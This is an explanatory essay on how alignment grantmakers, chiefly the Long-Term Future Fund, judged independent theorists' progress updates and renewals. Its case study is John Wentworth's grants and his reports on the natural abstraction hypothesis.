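# How grantmakers read progress updates from independent conceptual alignment researchers

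## How a solo theorist's grant is made and renewed

Conceptual alignment research is the part of AI safety research that uses definitions, arguments and mathematics rather than experiments on AI models. Like the experimental part, it aims for AI systems that reliably do what people want. Its researchers think some of the words in that aim, such as "want", are too vague to build on until someone makes them precise. Some of these researchers are independent, meaning that they live on personal grants and have no employer or supervisor overseeing their work. Most grants last six months to two years, after which the researcher has to persuade someone to fund the work again.

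In November 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that gave much of its money to AI safety, awarded the solo theorist Johannes C. Mayer $24,000 for six months. The fund's payout reports are public lists of grants, with written reasons for some of them. One of these reports, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives his purpose in a single line: to turn intuitions about goals, wanting and abilities into concepts that apply to computational systems.

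Most people would agree that a chess program in some sense tries to win, and that a stone rolling downhill does not try to reach the valley. A definition of "goal" has to make that distinction for any program, including ones nobody has written yet. A researcher working on this problem proposes a definition, looks for a program it classifies wrongly, revises the definition, and perhaps eventually proves something about every system that satisfies it. This work doesn't involve training models or improving test scores. After six months, the result may be that four definitions failed, for reasons the researcher can now explain. That is real progress if the reasons are correct and important, but a funder can't judge whether they are from an update that says only "I now understand why the obvious definitions fail."

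The LTFF faced this problem from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations and has small teams of fund managers evaluate applications and vote on them. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants, worth just under $35 million. Roughly two fifths of them were made between January 2022 and April 2023, when the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, about $37,000 each. In that period it accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding desk rejections, and its median response time was 29 days. The fund had grown abruptly. Asya Bergal, its chair, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it funded 34 of 211 applications in 2020 and 263 of 878 from March 2022 to March 2023.

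### From the form to the decision

An applicant filled in a form with a project and a budget, and chose whether the fund could publish a report on the grant. The two acceptance rates above imply that managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. Each remaining application went to one manager, who could ask people in the field who knew the applicant's work for a short reference. These references could strongly influence the decision. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) explained that it funded Shahar Avin's research on AI strategy because the managers thought well of his past work and several people they trusted had recommended him.

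For the April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) combined independent voting with discussion until its managers agreed. Later it relied on numerical ratings. The fullest public description of such a system is *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a related funder that shared managers with the Long-Term Future Fund. At the ARM Fund, a principal investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read both and add their own scores. The application passes if the average exceeds a threshold, which the ARM Fund puts between 2.5 and 3.

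Suppose the investigator gives a theorist 4 and two colleagues give 2 each. The average is 2.67, so the theorist gets the grant if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 3. Bergal and colleagues mention numerical ratings and a funding bar at the LTFF, so the LTFF probably worked in much the same way, though its exact scale and threshold are inferred. If it did, the two colleagues would have known a difficult piece of theory largely through the investigator's write-up, and one person's reading could nearly decide the grant.

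The assigned manager then adjusted the budget, and the chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed it. Managers commonly used 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry as a benchmark. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, explained in the same report that the discount was partly a defence against people who would apply because they expected little supervision and thought they could "get away without a ton of legible progress". This worry is hardest to dispel with theorists, because an honest one may also have little legible progress to show.

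Fund managers had little time for each application. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a manager put the fund's staff at around 1.5 full-time equivalents for some 250 grants a year. At 2,000 working hours a year per full-time position, that is twelve hours per grant made, and those hours also had to cover rejections and fundraising. Ozzie Gooen gave a similar estimate in 2021 of about ten hours to evaluate a typical $20,000 project. Ten hours is enough to read some of a researcher's posts and write to a few colleagues, but checking a long proof in an unfamiliar formalism could take all of it. One manager guessed that 5 to 20% of grants got an explicit numerical estimate. Zhang put the median waiting time at about one month and the average at about two, because some applicants waited much longer than most. Two months is a long gap for someone whose last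 grant has run out.

The funding bar also depended on how much money was available. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund raised it at the end of 2022, when money for such projects shrank, and that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. By mid-2023 the fund had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. A theorist who won six months' pay in the summer of 2022 therefore faced a higher bar at renewal, and could be refused because donations had fallen, even if the update was as good as the original application.

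### The fund from 2025 to its closure

Those figures describe the fund in 2022 and 2023, when it had four permanent managers and five guests. For early 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund went back from rolling decisions to rounds, with a deadline of 15 February, answers by 31 March and most of the money paid out by the end of April. Urgent applicants could use a fast track, at a substantially higher bar. The announcement listed independent researchers among the people the fund frequently supported. But in February a reader quoted the application page in a comment on the announcement by the Long-Term Future Fund (2024): the fund could not make grants with an end date after 31 August 2025. A theorist whose money arrived at the end of April could therefore plan for only four months. EA Funds' undated *Evaluation Process Update* gave registered charities priority after a pause in grantmaking and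 asked individuals to allow extra time.

In August 2026 the managers stepped down and the fund closed. Caleb Parikh, who led it by then, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had other work they thought more valuable, and other funders had set up large programmes in the field. He also wrote that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, caused disproportionate legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Parikh defended the fund's old practice of leaving decisions to people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations, because full-time grantmakers rarely come to understand any field deeply. The argument applies directly to conceptual work, where a reader without deep knowledge has little to judge by. The arrangement also led to the shortage of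 hours described above.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026. Evaluators there rank projects by priority, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost. The platform asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, plus some logistics, and lets them edit their answers after submitting. Before evaluators read an application, a screening team adds star ratings and a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. The announcement sets no penalty for a high score and no rule on AI-written applications. Evaluators can use AI tools that the platform provides. From the second round on, they will also see widely shared comments on past applicants,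 so they may read a returning theorist's application alongside comments on the previous one. The first recommendations are due by 23 October 2026.

Another $0.9 million or so is starting funding for the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor at EA Funds, which has a new full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists the usual grant as $10,000 to $150,000 and says individuals can apply, but describes the fund's purpose as getting new projects off the ground. In its launch announcement, EA Funds argues that organisations are the field's scarce resource. A theorist in their fourth year of working alone on the same definition fits these priorities poorly, although the announcement doesn't exclude them. The announcement gives no guidance on renewals.

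### Asking for a second grant

A renewal here means another grant to someone the same funder has paid before. The LTFF usually treated a request for one as just another application. The 2023 payout report lists successive grants to one researcher, Alexander Turner, as separate awards, each with its own sum and purpose.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave its clearest statement of what it wanted from renewals in a public question session in December 2020. When a reader noted how few individuals received a second or third grant, Adam Gleave, then a manager, replied that the fund was happy to renew if the applicant "has been making strong progress" and if working independently was still the best option for them. He named two recent renewals, Robert Miles and Joe Collman. He expected most grants to be one-offs, because many paid for a change of career or a single project, and said the bar tended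 to be higher for renewals than for first grants. The fund practised hits-based giving, backing projects that would probably fail for the sake of the few that might succeed greatly, but it did not want to pay again for something that was clearly not working.

That is a sensible rule for most kinds of project, but the word "clearly" makes it hard to apply to theoretical work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one research agenda in ten will eventually yield something important, that 30% of the good agendas produce a checkable result in their first year, and that 10% of the bad ones produce something that looks equally good. A checkable result then raises the chance that the agenda is good from 10% to 25%, while an empty year lowers it only to 8%. If good theory is slow, a lack of results is weak evidence of failure. A funder who waits for clear failure will therefore keep paying for a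 long time, but one who demands results will drop most of the good agendas along with the bad. The fund's published policy gave no guidance on choosing between these errors, so in practice each manager had to decide.

The managers disagreed about Gleave's other condition, that independence should still be the best option. Gleave thought it hard for people to do great work alone and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would make a good home for the applicant. He saw a first grant partly as a way to build a portfolio that an employer could later judge. On that view, a successful grantee often needs no renewal because they have a job. He reported that other managers worried more about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially academia, and were more willing to fund independent work. Bergal agreed with a commenter who pointed out that the organisations had too few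 places, so failing to get one was not strong evidence of low ability. Managers could therefore judge the same update differently for reasons unrelated to its content.

### What a renewal can rest on

A progress update is the researcher's own account of what they did and learned, sent privately to a funder or posted in public. The LTFF's reporting requirements for grantees are poorly documented. An old EA Funds application page listed grant sizes and response times but no reporting requirement or renewal procedure. The 2023 payout list does mention one written report, from a grantee who studied the regulation of prediction markets and had to give EA Funds his findings. That was a policy study with a natural end product, but individual grant agreements may have required something similar of theorists.

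Whatever its form, a theorist's update usually contains stated insights, which are claims that the researcher now understands something better and which the reader cannot check from the update alone. An example is "A definition of goals that looks only at behaviour is bound to fail." Such an insight may be the most valuable product of a year's work, but it is easy to write, and a researcher who is mistaken will state it as sincerely as one who is right.

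Visible artifacts are outputs that others can inspect, such as posts, proofs, papers, drafts or code. If the same researcher publishes two programs that behave identically and argues that only one of them has a goal, the insight becomes an argument that any reader can check for flaws. Someone still has to read the work, because a manager who merely counts posts will favour people who write quickly, and a proof that nobody has read is hardly better evidence than a stated insight. Theorists also differ in how much they show. John Wentworth, for example, put much of his work on public forums.

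A funder can also ask what other people think, but the value of their opinions depends heavily on how closely they have examined the work. Someone who gives a reference may know the researcher from years of conversation and never have checked any of the mathematics. Five such opinions may all go back to one well-regarded colleague. A technical reviewer checks the content of the work, including its definitions and proofs, and reports what holds. The reviewer can find that the central theorem is false, or true but trivial. Such a review takes many hours from someone with the right training. The LTFF spent roughly twelve hours of staff time per grant, so it could hardly have obtained technical reviews routinely, though it had time for references.

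Funders do not publish the updates that grantees send them, and the reasoning they do publish about those updates has gaps. From December 2021, LTFF grantees could decline a public report. In the discussion of that change by EA Funds (2021), a reader objected to the loss of transparency. Bergal answered that several people had not been applying because of the reports, and that an individual might reasonably fear for later job prospects or want to keep a request for mental health support private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, with grants totaling $1.41 million, declined a public report. Most of the others got a one-line public entry. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), when managers wrote at length they showed the text to the grantee before publication, which is considerate and presumably softens the criticism. Payout reports cover only grants that were made, so they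 omit updates that failed to win a renewal.

Because the updates are private, nobody outside the fund can compare the ones that succeeded with the ones that did not, or see what a theorist claimed and how far the manager believed it. A manager who publicly credits good references may have based the decision on the update and cited the references because they were easier to mention. Outsiders also can't learn what information the managers had when they voted by checking later what a grant produced.

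## John Wentworth, 2019 to 2025: what his funders said

Outsiders can follow John Wentworth's grants more easily than most theorists' because he published much of his work as he went and one fund manager explained at length why he deserved more money. Wentworth studies abstraction, or how a mind can summarize something complicated, such as a tree with billions of cells, using the few facts about it that matter elsewhere. His best-known claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same high-level concepts that humans use. If so, people might be able to find those concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what it should do.

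Between 2019 and 2025, funders made or recommended six grants for John Wentworth's work, totaling $753,000. They published reasons for the first three, which total $115,000.

| Date | Sum | Funder | Stated purpose | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | LTFF | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency | Two sentences |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | LTFF | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Four paragraphs |
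| Late 2021 | $50,000 | A private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation | Six months of general research | Two sentences |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | LTFF | A year of research on applications of natural abstraction | None |
| July 2023 | $200,000 | LTFF | No purpose in the payout report | None in the payout report |
| 2025 | $258,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support | None |

### Testimonials and forum posts

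The first grant paid Wentworth to work on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Habryka (2019) gave three reasons for it. Wentworth had attended a summer programme for fellows at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit known for theoretical alignment work, and researchers there were excited by the directions he proposed. Several alignment researchers had sent strong testimonials. He had also been posting his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, a public discussion site for the field, where several top researchers engaged with them substantively and commented favourably. Habryka called this last point one of the main reasons for the grant.

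The forum posts also set Wentworth apart from a similar applicant, Daniel Demski, who received the same sum in the same round for independent research in the same area. Like Wentworth, Demski had attended MIRI's summer programme and had testimonials, and researchers liked his ideas. Habryka didn't mention any forum posts in Demski's case.

Comments under a forum post are public, unlike a testimonial sent to a manager, so outsiders can see what a senior researcher objected to and how Wentworth answered. They also gave a fund with about twelve hours of staff time per grant a quick way to learn what other experts thought, since those experts had already read the work. Comments are still much weaker evidence than a technical review, because people comment on what interests them and few check a derivation line by line. But they seem a reasonable basis for a first grant of $30,000.

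### Hubinger's three arguments

The April 2021 grant is the only one for which a manager argued the case in detail. According to EA Funds, four of the six managers in that round gave Wentworth's application the maximum score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it. EA Funds did not publish who gave which score, the objections of the manager who scored it lower, or why the sixth abstained. The abstention was probably not due to a formal conflict of interest, because other entries in the same report include a note when a manager stepped aside, but this one does not.

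Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a temporary guest manager, wrote the explanation. He made three separate arguments.

Hubinger began with his inside view, his own understanding of the project. He thought that studying abstraction would help researchers work out what happens inside AI models, and that the natural abstraction hypothesis in particular would help them understand much better how models use concepts. The project built on "Alignment By Default", his favourite of Wentworth's posts. Wentworth argued there that human concepts have a non-negligible chance of being such natural features of the world that a trained model would pick up similar ones and turn out aligned without special effort. Whether that is true matters a great deal for strategy. Hubinger valued the project because it pointed in the right direction, but he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own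 mind much on that question.

Hubinger's second argument was that Wentworth had already done a lot of good work. Researchers who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure", Hubinger wrote, so that they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that excite only them. He said he would have supported the grant for this reason even if the current project had not excited him.

The third argument was an outside view, a judgement based on signs such as track record and expert opinion. Hubinger and two other MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, were very positive about Wentworth's work and wanted it to continue. Hubinger considered MIRI researchers a good group to ask about agent foundations, the branch of conceptual alignment research that studies what agents are and how they reason.

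Each argument seems to have been enough, or nearly enough, to persuade Hubinger, so it is hard to say which one was decisive. His remark that he would have voted yes regardless of the project suggests that past work carried the most weight. His published case rests on public work that he had read and liked. He did not mention the $30,000 grant of 2019 or any account of how Wentworth had used it, although his colleagues discussed other returning applicants' earlier grants in the same report. Even so, he was partly judging what Wentworth had done since that grant. "Alignment By Default" appeared in August 2020, nine months after the grant, and Hubinger had read many of the other posts. Wentworth also wrote publicly about his own progress in these years, and Hubinger may have read that writing without citing it.

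### What an update can change under "a sort of tenure"

If past work is enough to win a grant, it's unclear what a researcher could write in a progress update that would lose one. Read literally, Hubinger's argument implies that the description of the next project doesn't affect his vote. Apparently, it also wouldn't matter if an update said that the last project had failed or that the researcher now wanted to do something quite different.

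A more generous reading is that Hubinger wanted to protect a researcher's choice of topic from other people's tastes. On this reading, a manager who funds people on their record should still count poor work against them, even when the topic is unpopular. An update still matters because it helps show whether the person who wrote the good posts is still producing good work.

It would matter slowly, however. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manager rates each year's work out of ten and renews as long as the average over the whole record is at least 6.5. A theorist has three years rated 9, then several rated 3. The average falls to 7.5 after one poor year, 6.6 after two and 6.0 after three, so the manager renews twice after the work has gone bad. Those two renewals would cost $70,000 at the price of Wentworth's 2021 renewal ($35,000), or $360,000 at the $180,000 he received for a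 year in 2022. The manager could react faster by giving recent years more weight, but would then be offering less tenure.

Hubinger borrowed the word "tenure" from universities, which usually take several years to grant it and collect letters from outside referees first. He proposed his version about a year and a half after Wentworth's first grant, and didn't say how long the protection should last or what would end it. Unlike a tenured professor, who has a salary for life, Wentworth still had to apply again each time, and the other managers could have refused him. Hubinger was describing how he would vote, and the fund never adopted the idea as a rule.

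In the same report, Hubinger extended the tenure argument to support funding one researcher partly because of another's record. David Reber wanted $3,273 to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had described in a theoretical paper. Hubinger had mixed feelings because he suspected that the agent's safety guarantees would break down in deep learning. But he thought Cohen's record of useful research earned him support even for work that a manager didn't find compelling, and that this reasoning also applied to Reber because the two would work together directly. Hubinger had other reasons, including what Reber would learn, and the sum was tiny.

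The report *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka wrote that he had little information about Eziz, but that Wentworth's research seemed to be some of the most promising in the field and having more people work with him looked like a good bet.

Because of his tenure, Wentworth also seems to have been spared questions that other theorists faced. When Gleave recommended $60,000 for a year of Adam Shimi's theoretical research in 2021, he repeated his doubts about working alone, but was reassured because Shimi had research experience from a PhD, spoke to a mentor for about an hour a week and hoped to join an organisation. That mentor, Hubinger, did not discuss supervision or employment in Wentworth's case. A researcher's good posts may be enough to settle Gleave's worry, but only for the period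 they cover.

The best argument for tenure is that frequent evaluation harms research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, argues that people who must regularly justify their existence to funders waste time on it, avoid ambitious projects and bend their work towards whatever others can easily judge. He would give people who have done exceptional work more freedom than the expected value of their next project warrants, and would not make them prove their cost-effectiveness every year. Anonymous donors pay Mowshowitz to write with essentially no conditions, so he has both relevant experience and an obvious reason to like the idea. The argument seems particularly strong for theory, because someone who has to show a result in six months will choose problems that yield results in that time, and the problems that conceptual alignment researchers most want solved probably don't.

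Mowshowitz recommends unconditional money for people the donor is already confident in. Donors can be wrong about someone, and the more freedom they give, the longer they will take to find out. The tenure argument therefore depends on whether the past work was judged correctly. For Wentworth, that judgement came from Hubinger and a few other researchers.

### Referees from the applicant's own school

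All three people in Hubinger's outside view worked at MIRI, and one was Hubinger himself. He had already given his own opinion as the inside view, so the outside view added only two people, Garrabrant and Demski. They wrote *Embedded Agency*, the 2018 series of posts that popularized the term, and Wentworth's first grant had paid him to work on that topic. Researchers tend to think well of someone who takes up their question, so neither was a neutral observer of the subject.

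Hubinger answered that these were the right people to ask, and he was partly right. In 2021 few people outside MIRI's circle could have told a deep result in agent foundations from an old idea in new notation. Mathematicians likewise accept number theorists as referees for papers on number theory. Belonging to the same school doesn't guarantee praise either, since specialists are often the first to notice that a colleague's theorem is trivial.

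The LTFF needed to know whether Wentworth was good at agent foundations, and also whether agent foundations was likely to make AI safer. MIRI researchers were well qualified to judge his ability but poorly placed to judge the value of the field, because anyone who thought it worthless would probably not have been working at MIRI.

The scores partly answer this objection. Hubinger was the only one of the six managers working at MIRI at the time, so at least three managers from elsewhere gave the application the maximum score. This is good evidence that Wentworth's appeal went beyond one school if those managers had read his posts and formed their own views, but much weaker evidence if they had mostly read Hubinger's assessment. EA Funds did not publish how the managers arrived at their scores.

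Hubinger could have asked someone outside the fund to review Wentworth's application, as he did for another grant in the same report. That grant was $33,000 to an anonymous researcher, and for extra accountability the fund asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who had no role at the LTFF, to look at the application. Ziegler thought it looked "pretty solid." Hubinger reported no such check on Wentworth, and the recusal rules did not require one. They covered personal and working relationships, which is presumably why Hubinger took no part in the decision about Shimi. A rule that also excluded managers who shared an applicant's theoretical outlook might have left nobody able to understand the application.

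Wentworth later became a referee himself. The April 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues includes Thomas Larsen's assessment of a four-person team that asked for $167,480 to look for signs of dishonesty inside AI models. Larsen worried that none of them had an established research record, but strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, whose research the team was extending, made him "a lot more excited about the project". Wentworth was also a mentor in SERI MATS, a training programme to which the fund gave $316,000. People whom referees once vouched for end up vouching for others in every expert community, including the good ones, so this doesn't count against his judgement or theirs. But it means the number of approving experts can grow without an outsider checking the original work. Detailed technical reviews of Wentworth's research appeared in 2023, too late for the first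 four grants.

### Larger grants with shorter explanations

In late 2021 Hubinger recommended another $50,000, for six months of general research. He wrote that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him and that, given Wentworth's experience, he was "absolutely excited about him doing" open-ended research. This is close to the tenure argument in practice, because there was no longer a particular project to assess. Bergal listed the grant among those she found most exciting and referred readers to the fund's earlier writing about Wentworth.

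The LTFF passed this application to a private funder because its managers believed general research might include work that a charity could not legally pay for. They still intended to make similar grants themselves in future.

The change in purpose also affects what a reader can learn from an update. In April 2021 Wentworth agreed to develop tools for testing a hypothesis, so a reader could later check whether the tools existed, whether they worked and what the test had found. A grant for "general research" has no such specific goal, so a reader can judge an update on it only by whether the results seem interesting. That may well be the right way to fund a theorist who doesn't yet know which question will matter. But it depends more on the reader's ability to judge the research, at a time when the fund was publishing less about how its managers did so.

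In the same report, Bergal and colleagues said their write-ups were getting shorter because the fund was making more grants and its managers had limited time. They expected to write one sentence about most future grants and more about large or particularly interesting ones. Wentworth's next grant from the LTFF, in September 2022, was $180,000 for a year, almost five times the average grant of that period. But Bergal and colleagues gave it one line in a table, and wrote more about a $10,000 research retreat and a $23,544 podcast.

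Timing may explain this. Most of the fifteen or so longer write-ups in that report concern decisions made in 2023, which the managers would have remembered better. They may also have felt that the fund had already made its case for Wentworth, though that case was for a much smaller grant, and the guest manager who made it was no longer on the fund's list of managers in 2023. Earlier funding did not automatically make a write-up unnecessary, since the same report contains new explanations for two other theorists whom the fund had paid before, Alexander Turner and Vanessa Kosoy.

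Wentworth's funding rose from $50,000 for six months to $180,000 for a year, so the yearly rate rose from $100,000 to $180,000. Comparing only the totals would overstate any rise in the managers' confidence. The higher yearly rate may just reflect a new estimate of what Wentworth could earn elsewhere. If the fund applied its usual benchmark of 70% of industry pay, $180,000 corresponds to a job paying about $257,000. The managers published no calculation for his grant.

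Third-party lists of grants include another $200,000 from the LTFF in July 2023. Money was scarcer by then. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report that the fund approved 23.7% of the applications it fully evaluated in that period, compared with 50% in the previous one, and that its bar peaked around September 2023. A grant this large at that time suggests that the managers still ranked Wentworth very highly. Zhang and colleagues discuss only six grants, the largest of them $121,575, and link to a list of the rest, including his. They do say that the fund generally leans towards funding when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral. Habryka, who had praised Wentworth's research highly in 2021, was still a manager, and his enthusiasm could have been enough. That is a guess based on the fund's habits, since no one has published the votes.

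In 2025 the money came from a different funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises panels of evaluators called recommenders for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. It recommended $258,000 for research led by Wentworth. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks the sum down by panel but gives no reasons. Wentworth had been awarded $200,000 of it before the round ended, as an advance known as a Speculation Grant, so the round added $58,000.

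People from MIRI were again involved in the decision. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, sat on the six-member main panel, which accounted for $108,000 of the recommendation. A second panel accounted for $120,000. Its two named members, Nell Watson and Mowshowitz, do not work at MIRI, though Mowshowitz writes that he still values research in the style of agent foundations. The remaining $30,000 came from an average of all the recommenders' views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund marks a recommendation with an asterisk when a recommender wants to disown it publicly, and Wentworth's has none. Recommenders may publish their own inputs, but the announcement does not include them, so it doesn't show how much of the main panel's share was due to Soares and Bourgon.

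## What Wentworth wrote about his own progress

Wentworth also published reports on his own progress, the first about six months into the April 2021 grant and another every December since. They cover more than four years of work on one idea, so readers can compare what he expected one year with what he reported the next.

### The hypothesis and the plan to test it

A cup of tea contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, but predicting whether it will burn someone's tongue a minute from now takes little more than its temperature. Tracking the molecules wouldn't help, because every collision magnifies small measurement errors, and soon only a few quantities, such as the total energy, can still be predicted. An alien or a superintelligent AI would face the same limit, so it would probably also think about the tea in terms of temperature.

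The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this reasoning from tea to trees, cars and most other things people have words for. Wentworth split it into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and the third is that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. All three are easy to believe about temperature but harder to believe about justice. When Wentworth introduced the project, one reader pointed out that justice probably depends on the social instincts that humans happened to evolve.

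In that April 2021 introduction, Wentworth proposed an experiment for each claim. He would simulate a realistic system in detail and see whether a short summary was enough to predict distant parts of it. He would check whether people recognised the summary as a familiar concept. Then he would train AI models in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, and look for those abstractions inside the models.

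All of this required a practical way to calculate which information survives at a distance. The obvious method, a full table of probabilities, is unworkable because a chair made of 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states, would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. So Wentworth's first task was to build better tools. He then hoped to prove theorems about which minds learn which abstractions, and eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that detects the abstractions in any environment and presents them in a standard form. He committed to at least six months of work and set no date for the thermometer.

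### The update after six months

Wentworth opened his 2021 update, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, by calling it a "story telling" post, more about his research process and reasoning than about results. He first describes a setback. He had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and planned to extend it by treating more complicated systems as approximately linear within small regions. He expected this to give him quick experiments whose results would guide the theory.

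The plan failed because of chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow until they dominate. An approximation confined to a small region of a chaotic system can show how fast neighbouring paths separate, but not which information is lost. That depends on what happens to the paths after they leave the region and travel a long way before coming back near where they started. Wentworth wrote that he had half expected the approach to fail, though not so soon, and that he then went back to "glacially slow theorizing".

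The theorizing led to what he considered his most exciting result, the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. It concerns a system surrounded by a series of layers, where each layer receives information about the system only through the layer before it. That information can shrink from layer to layer but never grow, so it must level off. According to the theorem, any information that survives indefinitely is carried by quantities that are exactly equal from one layer to the next, much as the energy of a closed box of gas stays the same over time, and all other information is lost. One can therefore find a summary by solving equations for the conserved quantities, which is usually far easier than adding up the probabilities of all the possible states.

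Wentworth had found the core of this result two and a half months before he recognised it. He proved that information is perfectly conserved only through exact equalities of this kind, then dropped the idea as a dead end because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships and he wanted results about uncertain systems. He later noticed that the layers led to the same condition. If a funder had asked for a report during those months, he would have had to list his best result of the half-year as a failure.

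During the gap he spent a couple of months generalizing the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an old result in statistics. Roughly, it says that if a few numbers can summarize many variables, those variables must follow a probability distribution from a particular family. This result could narrow down what abstractions look like mathematically, but the original theorem was too restrictive for his purposes. He called the work tedious, and he still wasn't sure how to apply the new version when he finished.

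The table compares the promises in the introduction with what Wentworth reported.

| Promise, April 2021 | Report six months later | What kind of item it is |
|---|---|---|
| Practical algorithms for calculating abstractions in simulated systems | Nothing beyond the linear method he began with; extending it failed | Failure |
| A quick loop between experiments and theory | On hold while he worked on theory | Change of plan |
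| Experiments on the three claims | None yet; testing was the last of the next steps | Change of plan |
| Theorems about which minds learn which abstractions | None yet, but two theorems about abstractions themselves, each with its own post | Visible artifact, on a different question |
| A standard way to represent abstractions | A proposed general formula, with rough arguments and no general proof | Stated insight |
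| An abstraction thermometer | A feeling of being "very close" to a first version for simulations | Stated insight |

Judged by the introduction alone, the half-year was poor, because Wentworth delivered none of the promised tools. But someone who thought the Telephone Theorem was important could reasonably have considered the money well spent. A funder can't tell from the update which view is right and has to read the theorem to decide.

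### What a funder could check

The Telephone Theorem is the easiest part to check. Its argument is short, and someone who knows basic information theory could probably follow it in an afternoon. In December 2021 Wentworth described it as very simple. Its simplicity makes it more likely to be correct, but a simple theorem can also be trivial, and judging its importance takes wider knowledge of the field than checking its proof. The other theorem is less practical for a busy manager to check, since Wentworth advised readers to skip that post unless they wanted dense mathematics.

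A specialist could also check Wentworth's explanation that chaos rules out the linear approach, although he admitted that the intuition he offered was hand-wavy. It would be harder to tell whether a better researcher would have seen the problem in a week, which matters to a funder deciding how good Wentworth is.

Nobody outside could check how Wentworth spent those months or whether he was as close to the first milestone as he felt. A funder could still give his account some credit, because he reported the failure of his original plan near the beginning and at length, and he didn't pretend that the theorems were what he had set out to produce. This could be a sign that he would also be honest about bad news in future, but honest people often misjudge how close they are to a goal.

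Readers had similar trouble. One reviewer praised the update for showing that Wentworth was following his plan and keeping his pledge to inform the community, but thought the contents mattered less and advised most people to wait for the final report. This praise was for the reporting, so a mistaken theorem reported just as faithfully would have earned it too. Another reader, commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, asked what software, programming language and computing power the experiments would use. The reply was that this information would come in due course.

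### A hope with a date

In December 2021 Wentworth published *The Plan*, the first of his yearly reports. He wanted to clear up the basic confusions about what agents are, then build an AI that correctly learns human values. His median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as humans, was ten to fifteen years away. He gave his plan a better than 50/50 chance of working before AGI killed everyone.

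Much of his optimism depended on a prediction that within about five years, alignment researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask to sharing a general set of tools and problems, or that he would at least have such a set himself. He based the figure on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling. The abstraction thermometer was one way this could happen, but he wrote that he did not expect other people to find that possibility plausible yet. This is candid, but it leaves a funder with only his track record and the opinions of people who know him.

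*The Plan* also sets a dated target that readers can check, which makes it much more useful for judging progress than Wentworth's earlier feeling of being very close. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to the study of AI models while he moved on to other questions.

He also criticised MIRI, whose researchers had vouched for him to the LTFF. He argued that most of its past work had addressed not quite the right questions, because MIRI tried to design an AI with particular guarantees before understanding agents in general. He still called it the best organisation for this kind of research. The disagreement suggests that his recommenders weren't simply rewarding someone who copied their approach, although they agreed with him that the subject was worth studying.

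A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth reported that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this basically hadn't worked either. Another test, on abstractions within small parts of an image-generating network, had "worked quite well". He hadn't written up either experiment, so readers could not see what he had calculated or what counted as success.

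Wentworth was happier with his progress on theory, which he thought had advanced much faster than expected. He pointed to a published series of posts, *Basic Foundations*, as the main artifact. He had also found a proof about the mathematical form of abstractions that satisfied him, but he had not yet written it up. Progress towards practice had been slightly slower than expected. Wentworth noted that this combination can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but he wasn't yet worried because the difference was small. This was a good warning, though a funder might have wanted to know how large the difference would have to become before he worried.

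Wentworth also accounted for his time, which few updates do. He had accepted almost every conference or workshop invitation in the first half of the year and now considered that a mistake. He had also trained new researchers, mostly in the MATS programme, and written introductory arguments about alignment strategies. He estimated that the training saved each participant at least three years of working through the same bad ideas, so it may have been worth more than the missing algorithms. But he gave no evidence for the estimate, and a funder who paid for a theory of abstraction might value the training differently.

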